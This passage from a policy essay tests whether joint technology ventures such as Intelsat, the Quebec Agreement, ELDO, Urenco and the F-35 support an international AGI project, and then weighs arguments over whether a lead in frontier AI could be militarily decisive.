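Washington was also willing to let selected allies use its military satellites, normally at their own expense, so that they wouldn't build independent systems. It even offered several European states some help with the rocket they were developing through the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO). *U. S. Cooperation with the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO)* (Rostow, 1966) lists technology from the Atlas rocket, case by case, and technical advice based on experience with the Centaur upper stage. In return, their governments would have to agree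 not to use the help for nuclear missiles or for communications satellites outside Intelsat and the American defence system. They also couldn't pass it on without permission.

These conditions applied to allies. The offer to ELDO cites a memorandum from April 1964, whose subject the LBJ Library (2025) lists as American help with France's nuclear and missile programmes. So although no member of Intelsat was a Cold War rival, the United States worried about which of them could deliver a nuclear bomb.

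| Part of the technology | What other countries could get | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ground stations | Equipment, and American encouragement to build | Intelsat had to approve each station that used its satellites |
| Intelsat's satellites | Part ownership and royalty-free use of inventions | Under the 1964 terms, free use only within Intelsat's system |
| American military satellites | Use by selected allies | Only for security needs that commercial satellites couldn't meet |
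| Rockets | Launches, and an offer of some know-how to ELDO | No sharing through Intelsat, and no use for nuclear missiles |

This comparison has an advantage over the one between CERN and the Baruch Plan, because the decade, the leading country and most of the partners stay the same. The United States generally shared less as the equipment's military importance rose, as the critics would predict. But it also had a commercial reason to do so, since foreign ground stations brought customers to Intelsat, while foreign satellites and rockets could have created competitors. NSAM 338 was meant largely to protect the single global system, and it covered satellites with no military purpose. The pattern is therefore consistent with the critics' theory but doesn't confirm it.

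Advocates can also take some encouragement from Intelsat. Dozens of countries joined even though its leading member kept the most sensitive technology to itself, so a joint venture doesn't have to share everything to attract members.

### Important or decisive?

Hadshar and MacAskill connect Intelsat to AI in one sentence: "Like communication satellites, AGI has strong commercial and strategic significance." This is true, but "strategic" could mean either important or decisive.

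If the word means "important", then Intelsat does show that governments can share such a technology, and AGI is certainly one. But the category includes airliners and oil pipelines as well as missiles, so success with one member is weak evidence about the most dangerous ones. If the word means "decisive", AGI may belong in the category, but communications satellites don't, so Intelsat can't prove anything about its members. The argument is convincing against the critics only if the word changes meaning halfway through, which is the fallacy of equivocation.

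The two meanings also matter because one can lead a government to share a technology and the other to withhold it. The United States gained influence by sharing satellites, because every country that joined came to rely on a system that Americans had designed and largely ran. An advantage in a decisive technology comes from having something others lack, so it shrinks with each partner that gets the technology. Hadshar and MacAskill are right that strategic importance led the United States to cooperate on satellites, but the same concern for its position could lead it to keep AGI to itself.

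AI could well offer both kinds of advantage. An American government might want other countries to rely on American AI for much the same reasons it once wanted them to rely on American satellites, and Intelsat is a good precedent for that. Intelsat also refutes the cruder criticism that states share only what they don't care about, or never share when they are ahead.

Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge the difference. They offer Intelsat as a complement to other models, don't claim that a joint AGI project is the right approach, and include military uses as a separate item in their list of disanalogies. People who repeat the phrase "proof of concept" without that list are more likely to equivocate.

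### How Hadshar and MacAskill think AGI differs

The most important entry on the list is military. Hadshar and MacAskill expect AGI to matter more to armed forces than satellites did, because it could help with intelligence, cyberattacks, drones and weapons research. The United States might therefore be less willing to share it, and even if governments agreed to share it, the law might stop them. American arms export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite programmes.

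Their answer is to limit membership. A project could admit only the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Or it could give a few founders full access to the technology and a larger group of members less. They also suggest that AI might make sharing easier, for example by monitoring whether anyone was using the shared models for military purposes, though they consider this far from certain.

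Limited membership does make the project more feasible, but it does so by leaving out the countries the critics had in mind. Few critics would deny that Britain and the United States can share military technology. Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war. Intelsat's history also suggests that limiting membership to friendly countries wouldn't remove the problem completely, because the American restrictions on rockets and satellites were aimed at allies or neutrals. The Five Eyes trust one another more than Washington trusted Paris in 1964, so restrictions among them would probably be lighter.

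The United States also needs its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. Hadshar and MacAskill point to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes machines for producing them. This gives allies more bargaining power and the United States more reason to include them, although it could also slow negotiations. Despite this dependence, a Five Eyes project would leave out both Taiwan and the Netherlands. The version with two levels of membership could include them if they accepted the lower level.

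The benefits are also much larger. When Hadshar and MacAskill wrote, estimates put the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion, and AGI could be worth far more. They think this would make agreement easier, since even a small fraction of that would be enormous. That follows if governments care mainly about their own gains, but not if they care about relative gains. In the earlier example of Grieco's formula, a state gained 25 units and its partner 60, and with k at 1 the deal was worth −10 to the state. Multiply both gains by ten and the deal is worth 250 − 350 = −100. The state rejects both deals, and it has more reason to reject the larger one. Larger benefits should therefore make agreement easier among close allies, for whom k is low, but could make it harder between rivals.

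The last difference is who owns the technology. In the 1960s the American government had developed much of the satellite technology and controlled every American launcher, so it could decide what to share. Private companies lead in AI and own most of the chips, so a government that wanted to share their work would first have to buy it, regulate it or persuade the companies to cooperate. Hadshar and MacAskill expect governments to become more involved but don't know when. COMSAT is only a partial precedent. The American government created it partly to prevent AT&T from building a monopoly, but AT&T didn't yet have a working global system to hand over.

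### Could members stop the technology from spreading?

In an online discussion of the report, one reader objected that a project with several member countries might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make such a project a bad idea. Limiting membership reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because each additional government and contractor is another target for spies.

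Hadshar replied that some spread might be good, since it would keep power from becoming too concentrated. To control the rest, she suggested, the project could require strong information security from its contractors, and member governments could help protect AI developers in their own countries and forbid frontier development without such protection. She also pointed out that an AI project needn't share as much as Intelsat did. It could encrypt a model's weights and divide them among the founders, presumably so that none of them could run the model alone. She credited MacAskill with the further argument that countries inside the project would have less reason to develop frontier AI themselves and perhaps release it openly.

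Hadshar described Intelsat as having shared all its technical information, but the launcher exception makes it a better precedent for her proposal than she allowed. Its members accepted a venture that withheld the most dangerous information. They could do so fairly easily because they wanted telephone circuits, which they could use without knowing how rockets work. Members of an AI project could similarly use a model over a network without holding its weights. But whoever controlled the computers could cut them off, and a government might accept that risk more readily for telephone calls than for a system its economy or army depended on.

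Intelsat offers less support for MacAskill's argument. In February 1964 French officials told American diplomats that satellites were not purely a telecommunications matter, because strong national interests were involved, according to the State Department volume. European members later developed their own regional satellite system, and by 1979 they had a launcher, Ariane. Membership had given them a service and a share of the profits, but they still wanted independence. Membership did coincide with a delay of more than a decade, although Europe's rockets were so far behind in 1964 that much of the delay would probably have happened anyway. A country that could use a shared AI model but couldn't hold a copy would have similar reasons to keep a national programme going, unless the agreement banned such programmes, as MAGIC's would.

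## What happened to joint ventures in technologies that mattered militarily?

CERN's founders kept reactors out of their laboratory, and Intelsat's members kept rocket development out of their shared budget, so neither venture shows what happens when governments try to share the part of a technology that matters most to their armed forces. A fairer test would examine every attempt by two or more states to develop, own or run a militarily sensitive technology together, whatever the result. It would include plans that governments seriously negotiated, even if nobody built anything, but exclude sales of finished weapons and treaties that only limit weapons. No complete list of these attempts exists, but historians have documented enough since 1943 to start with ten.

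Writers on AI governance rarely choose cases this way. Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. This is a sensible way to check popular proposals, but it leaves out ventures that nobody wants to copy.

### Britain, the United States and the atomic bomb

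Britain and the United States built the first atomic bomb partly together, so states do sometimes share a decisive technology. British scientists were ahead in planning a bomb in 1941, and Britain responded coolly when the United States suggested a joint project. A year later the Americans had the lead and Britain wanted to join them, but by early 1943 American officials were holding back much of what they knew.

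According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Britain was the first country to start a concerted atomic bomb programme, but it had more pressing uses for its resources and moved its experts into the American project as a junior partner. Roosevelt and Churchill settled the terms of the collaboration at Quebec in August 1943. They agreed never to use the bomb against each other, to use it against anyone else only with the other's consent, and to give information to third countries only if both approved. Scientists working on the same problem in the two countries could exchange results freely, but access to the large plants that made uranium and plutonium for the bomb needed separate arrangements. Britain also let the American president decide what commercial use it could make of the work after the war.

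The partnership lasted as long as the war. In August 1946, the United States passed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred officials from giving other countries information about atomic weapons. The rupture was partly an accident, because the Quebec Agreement was secret and most members of Congress didn't know about it. But many officials who did know about it had little wish to keep sharing information once they had a working bomb and no longer needed British help.

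Britain went on alone and tested an atomic bomb in 1952. Cooperation with the United States resumed in 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. That year Congress let officials share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress by themselves, and Britain was the only one that qualified. The Mutual Defence Agreement the two countries signed in July 1958 is still in force. In 1962 the United States agreed to supply Britain with submarine-launched Polaris missiles under the Nassau Agreement.

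The wartime bomb project shows that allies can jointly build a weapon they expect to be decisive. However, they were at war with a common enemy that they feared would get the bomb first, and the stronger partner stopped sharing soon after the bomb worked. It resumed sharing when the weaker partner had its own bomb and there was less to lose. In an AI project among allies, the leading member might likewise stop sharing once it had a working system and doubted that it still needed the others.

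The project also leaked. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. The Americans had relied on British security checks. Some of the other spies were American, so keeping Britain out would have reduced the leaks but not ended them.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The Baruch Plan, known as a disarmament scheme, also proposed a large joint venture. It was based on a report that a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had completed in March 1946, with help from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory. Under the report's proposal, an Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and refineries, run its own reactors, and do research on both atomic weapons and peaceful uses. It would spread its plants across several countries so that, if the system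 collapsed and each government seized the plants on its soil, none would gain a large advantage.

Baruch left mining and refining to private companies and added swift punishment for violators. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had instead relied on openness and cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the two plans. The Soviet Union answered within days by proposing a treaty to ban atomic weapons, which only the United States had at the time. Countries would destroy their weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect and punish violators under their own laws. The proposal did not include any joint ownership.

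Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more causes than it needed. One was the order of the plan's steps, which began with a survey of Soviet uranium and ended, at an unspecified date, with the surrender of American bombs. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its secrecy about its research and about its ore, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. The United States could have withdrawn after the survey, knowing where the Soviet mines were and still holding all its bombs.

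Any inspection system open enough to reassure the Americans that the Soviet Union had no secret programme would also have shown them what to bomb. The Soviet government also regarded wide foreign access to its territory as a threat in itself. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have given one side enough information without endangering the other.

Neither government wanted a deal very badly. Many American officials thought the bomb gave them diplomatic power and made up for their smaller army in Europe. They also expected to keep their monopoly for years because they believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and skilled industry. Stalin had committed fully to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and doesn't seem to have feared an arms race. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Mistakes also hurt the negotiations.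 Baruch, for example, fixated on the Security Council veto, which would hardly have mattered once a violation had brought the powers to the edge of war. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan.

Most of these obstacles came from the bomb's military importance, as critics of the CERN comparison would expect. But the two governments were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, which would have damaged any joint venture between them. In 1947 the Soviet Union turned down Marshall aid, which involved no weapons. The Baruch Plan therefore can't show how much of the trouble came from the technology and how much from the relationship. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the plan is a single observation, and put more weight on how people reasoned at the time than on the outcome.

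They also think a deal would have been easier if the two countries had been equally strong, because each could have given up the same things at the same time. A large American lead helped Intelsat, since the partners had no other way to get a satellite. A lead seems to make cooperation easier when the leader offers others a service, and harder when it asks them to stop competing. Proposals for AI that combine a shared laboratory with a ban on outside development, as MAGIC does, would do both.

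### European plans for a common army and a common bomb

In 1952 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty to create the European Defence Community, which would have had a common army, budget and arms programme. France had proposed it as a way to rearm West Germany without giving it its own army. But in August 1954 the French parliament dropped the treaty by 319 votes to 264. Many deputies didn't want to merge the French army into a body that Britain refused to join, and some opposed any German rearmament. Stalin's death and the end of the Korean War had also made the plan look less urgent. West Germany joined NATO the next year with its own forces, after promising not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory.

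The Community is a borderline case because it concerned soldiers more than technology. It also required far deeper cooperation, in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, than CERN's members had agreed to. Its failure may be better evidence of how much sovereignty governments will give up than of which technologies they will share.

The same six countries then considered a joint plant for enriching uranium, which means raising the proportion of the isotope that splits most easily. Power stations usually need uranium with a few percent of this isotope and bombs need about 90 percent, but similar equipment can produce both. In February 1956 President Eisenhower offered the six countries 20 tonnes of enriched uranium to buy or rent for research and power. Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, conceded a month later that this cheap American supply made a European plant less important. France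 tried again in December, but the talks never got beyond technical questions, according to CVCE's *Plans for a European isotope separation plant*.

France next tried a smaller group with a more openly military purpose. In November 1957, weeks after Sputnik, the defence ministers of France, West Germany and Italy signed a secret protocol on developing modern weapons together, including nuclear research. In January 1958 the Italian minister told American diplomats that each country wanted a small stockpile of atomic warheads by 1963. In April the ministers agreed to share the cost of a French enrichment plant. Italian atomic officials were prepared to pay about 10 billion lire a year in return for 60 kilograms of uranium enriched to 95 percent.

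Charles de Gaulle returned to power in France and suspended the nuclear work on 17 June, on the grounds that countries should never share atomic weapons. The project was already weak, though historians have often given his decision as the reason it failed. Italy had little money for it and soon withdrew from the plan for the plant. The West German air force was about to choose American aircraft, which could not easily have carried a French bomb. Washington and London also disliked the idea of a separate European deterrent. Their diplomats had been uneasy even about an earlier arrangement between France and West Germany, according to the archive's notes on Isenbergh's *Franco-German Coordination of Advanced Weapons Research, Development, and Production* (1957).

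It isn't entirely clear when the three countries gave up. According to the archive's description, the Italian Ministry of Defense's *Tripartite Military Agreement* (1960) summarises progress on "co-owned nuclear weapons", two years after de Gaulle's decision. Military committees from the three countries kept meeting into the early 1970s, mostly about conventional arms. In May 1960 one of them listed seven types of air-to-ground missile, four of which were meant to carry nuclear warheads. The only type that all three delegations could agree on was conventional. So the three countries may have kept discussing joint nuclear weapons after 1958 without producing one.

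Five years after de Gaulle's decision, American intelligence was still looking for signs of a revival. *Franco-German Military Nuclear Cooperation* (Hughes, 1963) found no clear evidence that West Germany was helping with French weapons or had agreed to do so. A French official in Bonn told the Americans that France was "still conscious of the past" and that joint research with Germany on atomic weapons didn't fit its policy. The two countries now cooperate on nuclear matters but still build nothing nuclear together. In July 2026 they announced that German conventional forces would join a French nuclear exercise before the end of the year, the South China Morning Post reported.

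### A nuclear fleet for NATO

The United States proposed the Multilateral Force to its allies as an alternative to national nuclear weapons. In the version the Kennedy administration promoted in 1963, NATO members would jointly own 25 surface ships, each with eight Polaris missiles and a crew from several countries. Washington would keep a veto over firing. Sailors from several NATO countries served together on an American destroyer in 1964 and 1965 to test whether mixed crews could work, and by most accounts the test succeeded.

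The allies disagreed about whether the fleet was worth having. France would not take part, and its foreign minister told his British counterpart that the fleet might whet "the German appetite" for atomic weapons, according to Hughes. The British government had its own bombs and was unenthusiastic. West Germany was keener, and Italy saw the fleet as its only realistic way into nuclear strategy. But both would have paid for a share in missiles that neither could fire without American permission.

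President Johnson stopped pressing the allies to agree to the joint venture at the end of 1964. Two years later the United States circulated a draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that barred states with nuclear weapons from transferring them to any recipient, including an alliance. The Soviet Union had insisted on this, and the Italian government felt betrayed. By then the Americans valued an agreement with their main rival to limit nuclear weapons more than a joint venture with their allies. NATO members received a nuclear planning committee instead.

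### Why did Europe's joint rocket fail?

The rocket that ELDO, the European launcher organisation, tried to build began as a weapon that followed an earlier attempt at cooperation. In 1954 the American defence secretary, Charles Wilson, suggested that Britain develop a ballistic missile with a range of 1,500 miles while the United States developed one with a range of 5,000. The British minister responsible hoped for a joint project with complete access to American expertise. But the American military chiefs restricted the most sensitive information, and visits to each other's facilities showed that Britain was behind in most areas. *The Launch of ELDO* (Krige, 1993) reports that Wilson decided in November 1955 to build a medium-range missile without the British. Britain developed its own, Blue Streak, although British companies got a good deal of American help, including the design rights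 to an engine.

Britain cancelled Blue Streak as a weapon in April 1960. The missile could not be moved and took up to seven minutes to fire, so a Soviet attack might have destroyed it on the ground, and completing and installing it would have cost around £500 million. The government had already spent £60 million, so it looked for partners to help turn the missile into a satellite launcher. Britain offered it to its neighbours only after deciding it was a poor weapon. The government's chief scientific adviser considered such liquid-fuelled rockets obsolete.

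Under the treaty that founded ELDO in 1962, Britain provided the first stage of the rocket, France the second and West Germany the third. Italy provided the nose cone that would protect the satellite, Belgium the tracking, the Netherlands the radio links and Australia the launch site. According to the Science Museum Group's *European Launcher Development Organisation*, the rocket, called Europa, flew ten times and never put a satellite into orbit. It cost three times the original estimate (The Independent, *Don't worry about one flop on the launch pad*), and the members abandoned it in 1973.

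The immediate causes were technical. *The Europa syndrome* reports that the parts worked when engineers tested them separately but failed when flown together. On one flight in 1970, for example, the nose cone failed to come off, so the rocket was too heavy to reach orbit.

Politics helps explain why the engineers struggled to make the parts fit. The members didn't want any one country to dominate, so nobody had firm control of the whole rocket. Krige argues that political aims shaped the programme far more than technical realities did, and that it came together only because Britain was trying to join the Common Market, the forerunner of the EU. De Gaulle vetoed the British application in 1963, which took away one of Britain's main reasons for paying. Britain threatened to leave ELDO in 1966, and the other members made concessions to keep it in (Krige and Russo, 2000, *A History of the European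 Space Agency*). One was to cut Britain's share of the cost from about 39 percent to 27.

Military sensitivity explains much less of ELDO's failure than who was in charge. Most of the same countries took part in its successor, Ariane, which was also a large rocket. This time France paid about two-thirds of the original cost and its space agency led the work, and Ariane succeeded. The members had changed who was in charge, while rockets remained about as important militarily. So although ELDO failed in a sensitive technology, critics can't fairly say it failed because of that sensitivity.

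### Urenco and the stolen centrifuges

In March 1970, thirteen years after the six countries failed to agree on an enrichment plant, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo, in which they agreed to enrich uranium together, and set up a company called Urenco. It uses gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin so fast that the slightly heavier isotope moves towards the wall. A plant needs thousands of them connected in series. Engineers can produce material for a bomb by rearranging the connections or passing the uranium through again.

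The three governments, only one of which had nuclear weapons, dealt with this danger through rules. The treaty forbids the joint companies to produce weapons-grade uranium for bombs, and forbids the governments to use the collaboration to help any state without nuclear weapons acquire them. A committee of the three governments supervises the company and must approve any transfer of the technology to others. International inspectors visit the plants. Urenco has enriched uranium for power stations ever since and is one of the world's largest suppliers.

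The changes since 1957 were mainly commercial. European countries were building power stations and didn't want to depend on American fuel, and centrifuges promised to use far less electricity than the older enrichment method. Each of the three countries had also been working on its own centrifuge, so each brought something to the company. Enrichment was no less important militarily, and if anything governments understood the danger better than before, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force the day after the three countries signed their agreement at Almelo.

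But Urenco failed to keep its centrifuge technology secret. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job with a Dutch subcontractor that worked on the centrifuges. His employer asked him to help translate German design documents, and he spent time at the plant in Almelo. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copies of the designs and a list of suppliers. His centrifuges later enriched uranium for Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and his network sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

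Because the countries were partners, weak security in the Netherlands exposed a German design to Khan. A purely Dutch project might also have employed him, but he would presumably have stolen only what that project had. Fuchs had similarly gained access to American secrets after passing British vetting. A joint AI laboratory would also be only as secure as its most careless member or contractor.

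Some later ventures have tried to reduce this risk by sharing the product without sharing the design. In *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, excerpted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Rosenthal and Stern describe multinational fuel plants in which the country that owns the technology doesn't show it to its partners. The United States accepted similar terms for Urenco's plant in New Mexico. Hadshar similarly suggests that members of an AI project could use a model without holding a complete copy of it.

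### A fighter with closed software

The F-35 fighter is a recent weapon that allies developed together. The United States led the programme, and eight countries joined it in the early 2000s: Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Canada, Australia, Denmark and Norway. They helped pay for development in return for work for their companies and some influence over the design. Britain paid the most of the eight, about $2 billion. The aircraft was late and far over budget, but it entered service in 2015, and partners have received hundreds.

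The United States refused to give any partner, including Britain, the source code for the F-35's software, so its allies depend on American updates. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the programme, even though Turkey was a NATO member and its companies made hundreds of parts for the aircraft. Turkey had bought a Russian air defence system, and the United States expelled it because the system's radar might have revealed how to detect an F-35.

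### Does alliance matter more than low stakes?

| Venture | Technology | Members | Allies or rivals? | What they shared or planned to share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement, 1943 | Atomic bomb | US, Britain, with Canada | Allies at war | Research, and limited access to plants | Built the bomb; US stopped sharing in 1946 and resumed in 1958 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All dangerous atomic work | Open to UN members | Rivals | Mines, plants and research | Never adopted |
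| European Defence Community, 1952 | Army and arms production | Six West European states | Allies | Troops, budget and weapons | France rejected it in 1954 |
| Anglo-American missile plan, 1954 | Ballistic missiles | US, Britain | Allies | Division of work, some designs | Separate programmes from 1955 |
| European enrichment plant, 1956 | Enriched uranium | Same six states | Allies | Cost and fuel | Talks failed in 1957 |
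| Three-country project, 1957 | Nuclear and other modern weapons | France, West Germany, Italy | Allies | Research and an enrichment plant | Nuclear work suspended in 1958 |
| ELDO, 1962 | Rocket derived from a missile | Six European states and Australia | Allies | Cost, with each stage made nationally | No satellite in orbit; rocket abandoned in 1973 |
| Multilateral Force, 1963 | Nuclear missiles at sea | US and several NATO members | Allies | Ships, crews and cost, with a US veto | Abandoned by 1966 |
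| Urenco, 1970 | Enriched uranium | Britain, West Germany, Netherlands | Allies | Centrifuges, plants and profits | Still operating; Khan stole designs |
| F-35, from 2001 | Fighter aircraft | US and eight partners | Allies | Cost, production and aircraft, but no source code | In service; US expelled Turkey |

Three of the ten ventures produced what their members wanted. All three were among allies, but so were six of the seven failures. Alliance looks close to necessary for sharing a sensitive technology, but it is clearly not sufficient.

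There is very little evidence that partners must be allies for such a venture to succeed. Allies succeeded in three of nine attempts, and rivals failed in their only one. If rivals had the same one-in-three chance of success, a single attempt would still fail two times out of three. They would have to fail eight times in a row before chance became an unlikely explanation by the usual 5 percent standard, since (2/3)⁸ is about 0.04. Rivals have made few serious attempts, perhaps because they expected them to fail, so the missing cases count somewhat in the critics' favour, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

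The table also can't show whether low military stakes matter, because every venture in it had military importance. Answering that requires adding back the civilian ventures. CERN and Intelsat succeeded among friendly and neutral countries, while the joint fusion laboratory that CERN's managers proposed in 1958 failed among much the same group. ITER's members include rivals, who are still building it together. Friendly countries have therefore shared sensitive technologies, and rivals have shared a less sensitive one, but none of these ventures involved rivals building a highly sensitive technology together.

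This suggests that alliance and low stakes partly substitute for each other. Powell's account of relative gains implies the same, since a partner's new strength threatens a state only if the partner might use it against that state. A state can accept the risk because the partner is a friend or because the technology adds little to the partner's strength. On this view, asking which of the two conditions better predicts success is a mistake. An AI project among close allies would meet one of them, and a project between the United States and China would probably meet neither.

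Critics who say that low stakes explain the successes are too pessimistic about allies. The Quebec Agreement, Urenco and the F-35 show that allied governments sometimes share technologies that matter militarily. Advocates of a joint AI project among friendly democracies have better reason to cite these examples than CERN, but they would also have to mention the European Defence Community and the Multilateral Force, which both failed.

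An alliance can also make a joint venture less necessary. American uranium undercut the European enrichment plant, and American protection gave West Germany and Italy less reason to build a bomb with France. Rosenthal and Stern list security alliances among the main tools for discouraging countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. A country that can rely on an ally's AI may similarly see little point in paying for a share in a joint laboratory, unless it begins to doubt the ally.

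Leadership may matter as well. The United States dominated the wartime bomb project and the F-35, and Ariane succeeded under French leadership after ELDO, which had no leader, failed. But Urenco succeeded with three roughly equal members, and the Multilateral Force was never established despite having an obvious leader. With so few cases, almost any explanation will have an exception.

The results also depend on judgment calls on which reasonable people could differ. Counting the Quebec Agreement as a failure, because the United States broke it off, gives allies two successes in nine attempts. Treating the 1958 renewal as a separate success and leaving out the European Defence Community, because it was mainly an army, gives them four in nine. The allied success rate could therefore range from 22 to 44 percent before anyone adds a new case.

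Including more cases would change the results further. The Soviet Union helped China towards an atomic bomb in the late 1950s and then withdrew, and the two allies were close to war within a decade. France secretly helped Israel build the reactor at Dimona without a formal alliance. Both cases were closer to aid than to joint ventures, but a slightly broader rule would include them, along with dozens of European aircraft and missile programmes, many of which worked. Secrecy adds to the uncertainty. The three-country protocol of 1957 was secret when the ministers signed it, and other governments may have dropped similar plans without leaving papers that historians can read.

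### Agreements to limit weapons

People who want to show that rivals can cooperate on dangerous technology often cite arms control instead, which has a better record than joint ventures. In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Only ten have ever acquired their own, according to Vermeer, and one, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to limit nuclear tests and missiles while preparing for war with each other.

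These agreements are evidence about a different kind of cooperation, because a government can accept a limit without teaching its rival anything. In an excerpt from *Army of None* included in BlueDot Impact's compilation, Paul Scharre argues that countries respect limits on weapons mainly because they fear retaliation in kind. Britain and Germany didn't use poison gas against each other in the Second World War, although Germany murdered millions of people with gas in its camps. This kind of restraint requires each side to have the weapon or be able to get it, but it doesn't require their scientists to trust each other.

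The successes of arms control don't transfer to joint ventures either. Scharre finds that complete bans have generally lasted better than complicated rules about how to use a weapon, because everyone can tell when someone has broken a ban. A ban on training AI systems above a certain size would have some of that simplicity, but a joint laboratory would need detailed rules about who could use what, which is closer to the kind of agreement that has tended to fail.

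Rivals have also worked together on keeping dangerous technology safe. From 1994, American and Russian weapons laboratories cooperated on the security of warheads and nuclear material, and American and Chinese scientists began similar exchanges. They mostly shared procedures and general methods, and did not discuss weapon designs. The Chinese exchange ended in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets, while the Russian one continued until 2005. These exchanges are a closer precedent than the Baruch Plan or CERN for an AI safety laboratory like the one Ho and colleagues propose, because rivals cooperated on the safety of a highly sensitive technology without having to help each other build better weapons.

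## Is frontier AI strategically decisive?

The lack of successful ventures between rivals counts against a US-Chinese AI laboratory, but how much depends on whether frontier AI is more like the atomic bomb or the communications satellite.

Some people who argue about whether frontier AI is strategically decisive are asking whether armies find AI useful today, and armies plainly do. Others are asking whether a lead in AI could let one state dominate the rest, which nobody yet knows. A government deciding whether to join a shared laboratory has to act on its beliefs about the second question, and so far governments seem undecided.

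### Military use today

In 2024, the US Department of Defense began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in connection with military operations, according to a court order that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Claude was also used in the war with Iran in 2026, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* (2026).

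Ukraine relies on AI even more heavily. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that the country makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day, and that drones cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties. Ukrainian software finds targets almost immediately in satellite images and in footage from drones and hacked security cameras. Manufacturers use what they learn from soldiers at the front to improve their products within weeks.

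Much of this doesn't need frontier AI, though. A program that keeps a drone on course after the enemy jams its radio link can run on a cheap chip. The drone war shows that AI matters to armies, but not that the country with the best general-purpose models will win. Ferguson himself thinks the United States, despite its world-leading AI industry, lost a war with Iran that it should have won, because its weapons were obsolete and it had too few drones. But he expects the balance to move towards large powers as models in data centres take control of huge drone forces.

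### Could a lead become decisive?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gave the best-known argument that frontier AI could be strategically decisive in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. In one of them, *The Project*, he wrote that advanced AI would be "an utterly decisive military technology" and that AGI would belong in a category "more like nukes than the internet". He mostly meant superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, which he expected soon after AGI. Lawfare pointed out that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis, which gives him an interest in others believing it but doesn't make it wrong.

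Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* explains how a lead would become decisive. A state with superintelligence would have the equivalent of billions of brilliant scientists and engineers working day and night. They might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, and robot factories would mass-produce the resulting weapons. He compares this with the 1991 Gulf War, when a US-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

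How much a lead matters depends on how fast technology is advancing. If a century of progress takes ten years, a state that is two years ahead has a lead equal to 20 years of progress at the usual speed. Aschenbrenner also says that a lead of a few months might be enough. But at that pace, three months equal only two and a half years of ordinary progress. For three months to equal 20 years, technology would have to advance 80 times as fast as usual. His argument for the shorter lead assumes that AI systems improve themselves so quickly that they go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months. The leader could then cripple an enemy's forces by hacking them, before anyone had built new weapons.

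The Gulf War is also a poor guide to a conflict between the United States and China. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition bombed its forces for more than five weeks before attacking on the ground. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent too. Better sensors might find submarines, tiny drones might sabotage missiles before launch, and improved defences might shoot down the rest. All of this would have to work almost perfectly the first time, because a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities, and the attacker couldn't rehearse against the real arsenal. Unless the lead appeared very suddenly, the other side would also have time to build more missiles or hide them better. So a decisive lead is possible, but it requires much more than better AI.

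Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that new capabilities change the world so quickly. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving fast, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Two of the three had earlier argued, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, for seeing AI as "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are.

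The same point applies to weapons. An army has to test new equipment, manufacture it, train people to use it and persuade commanders to trust it. If these steps let an army absorb new technology at only three times the usual speed, however fast its AI systems invent things, a two-year lead would be worth six years on the battlefield instead of 20. That is a serious advantage, but far smaller than the one in the Gulf War.

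Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, no state will be the only one with advanced AI for long, so the technology is unlikely to be decisive. They are sceptical about rapid self-improvement too. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better given how fast AI has been improving.

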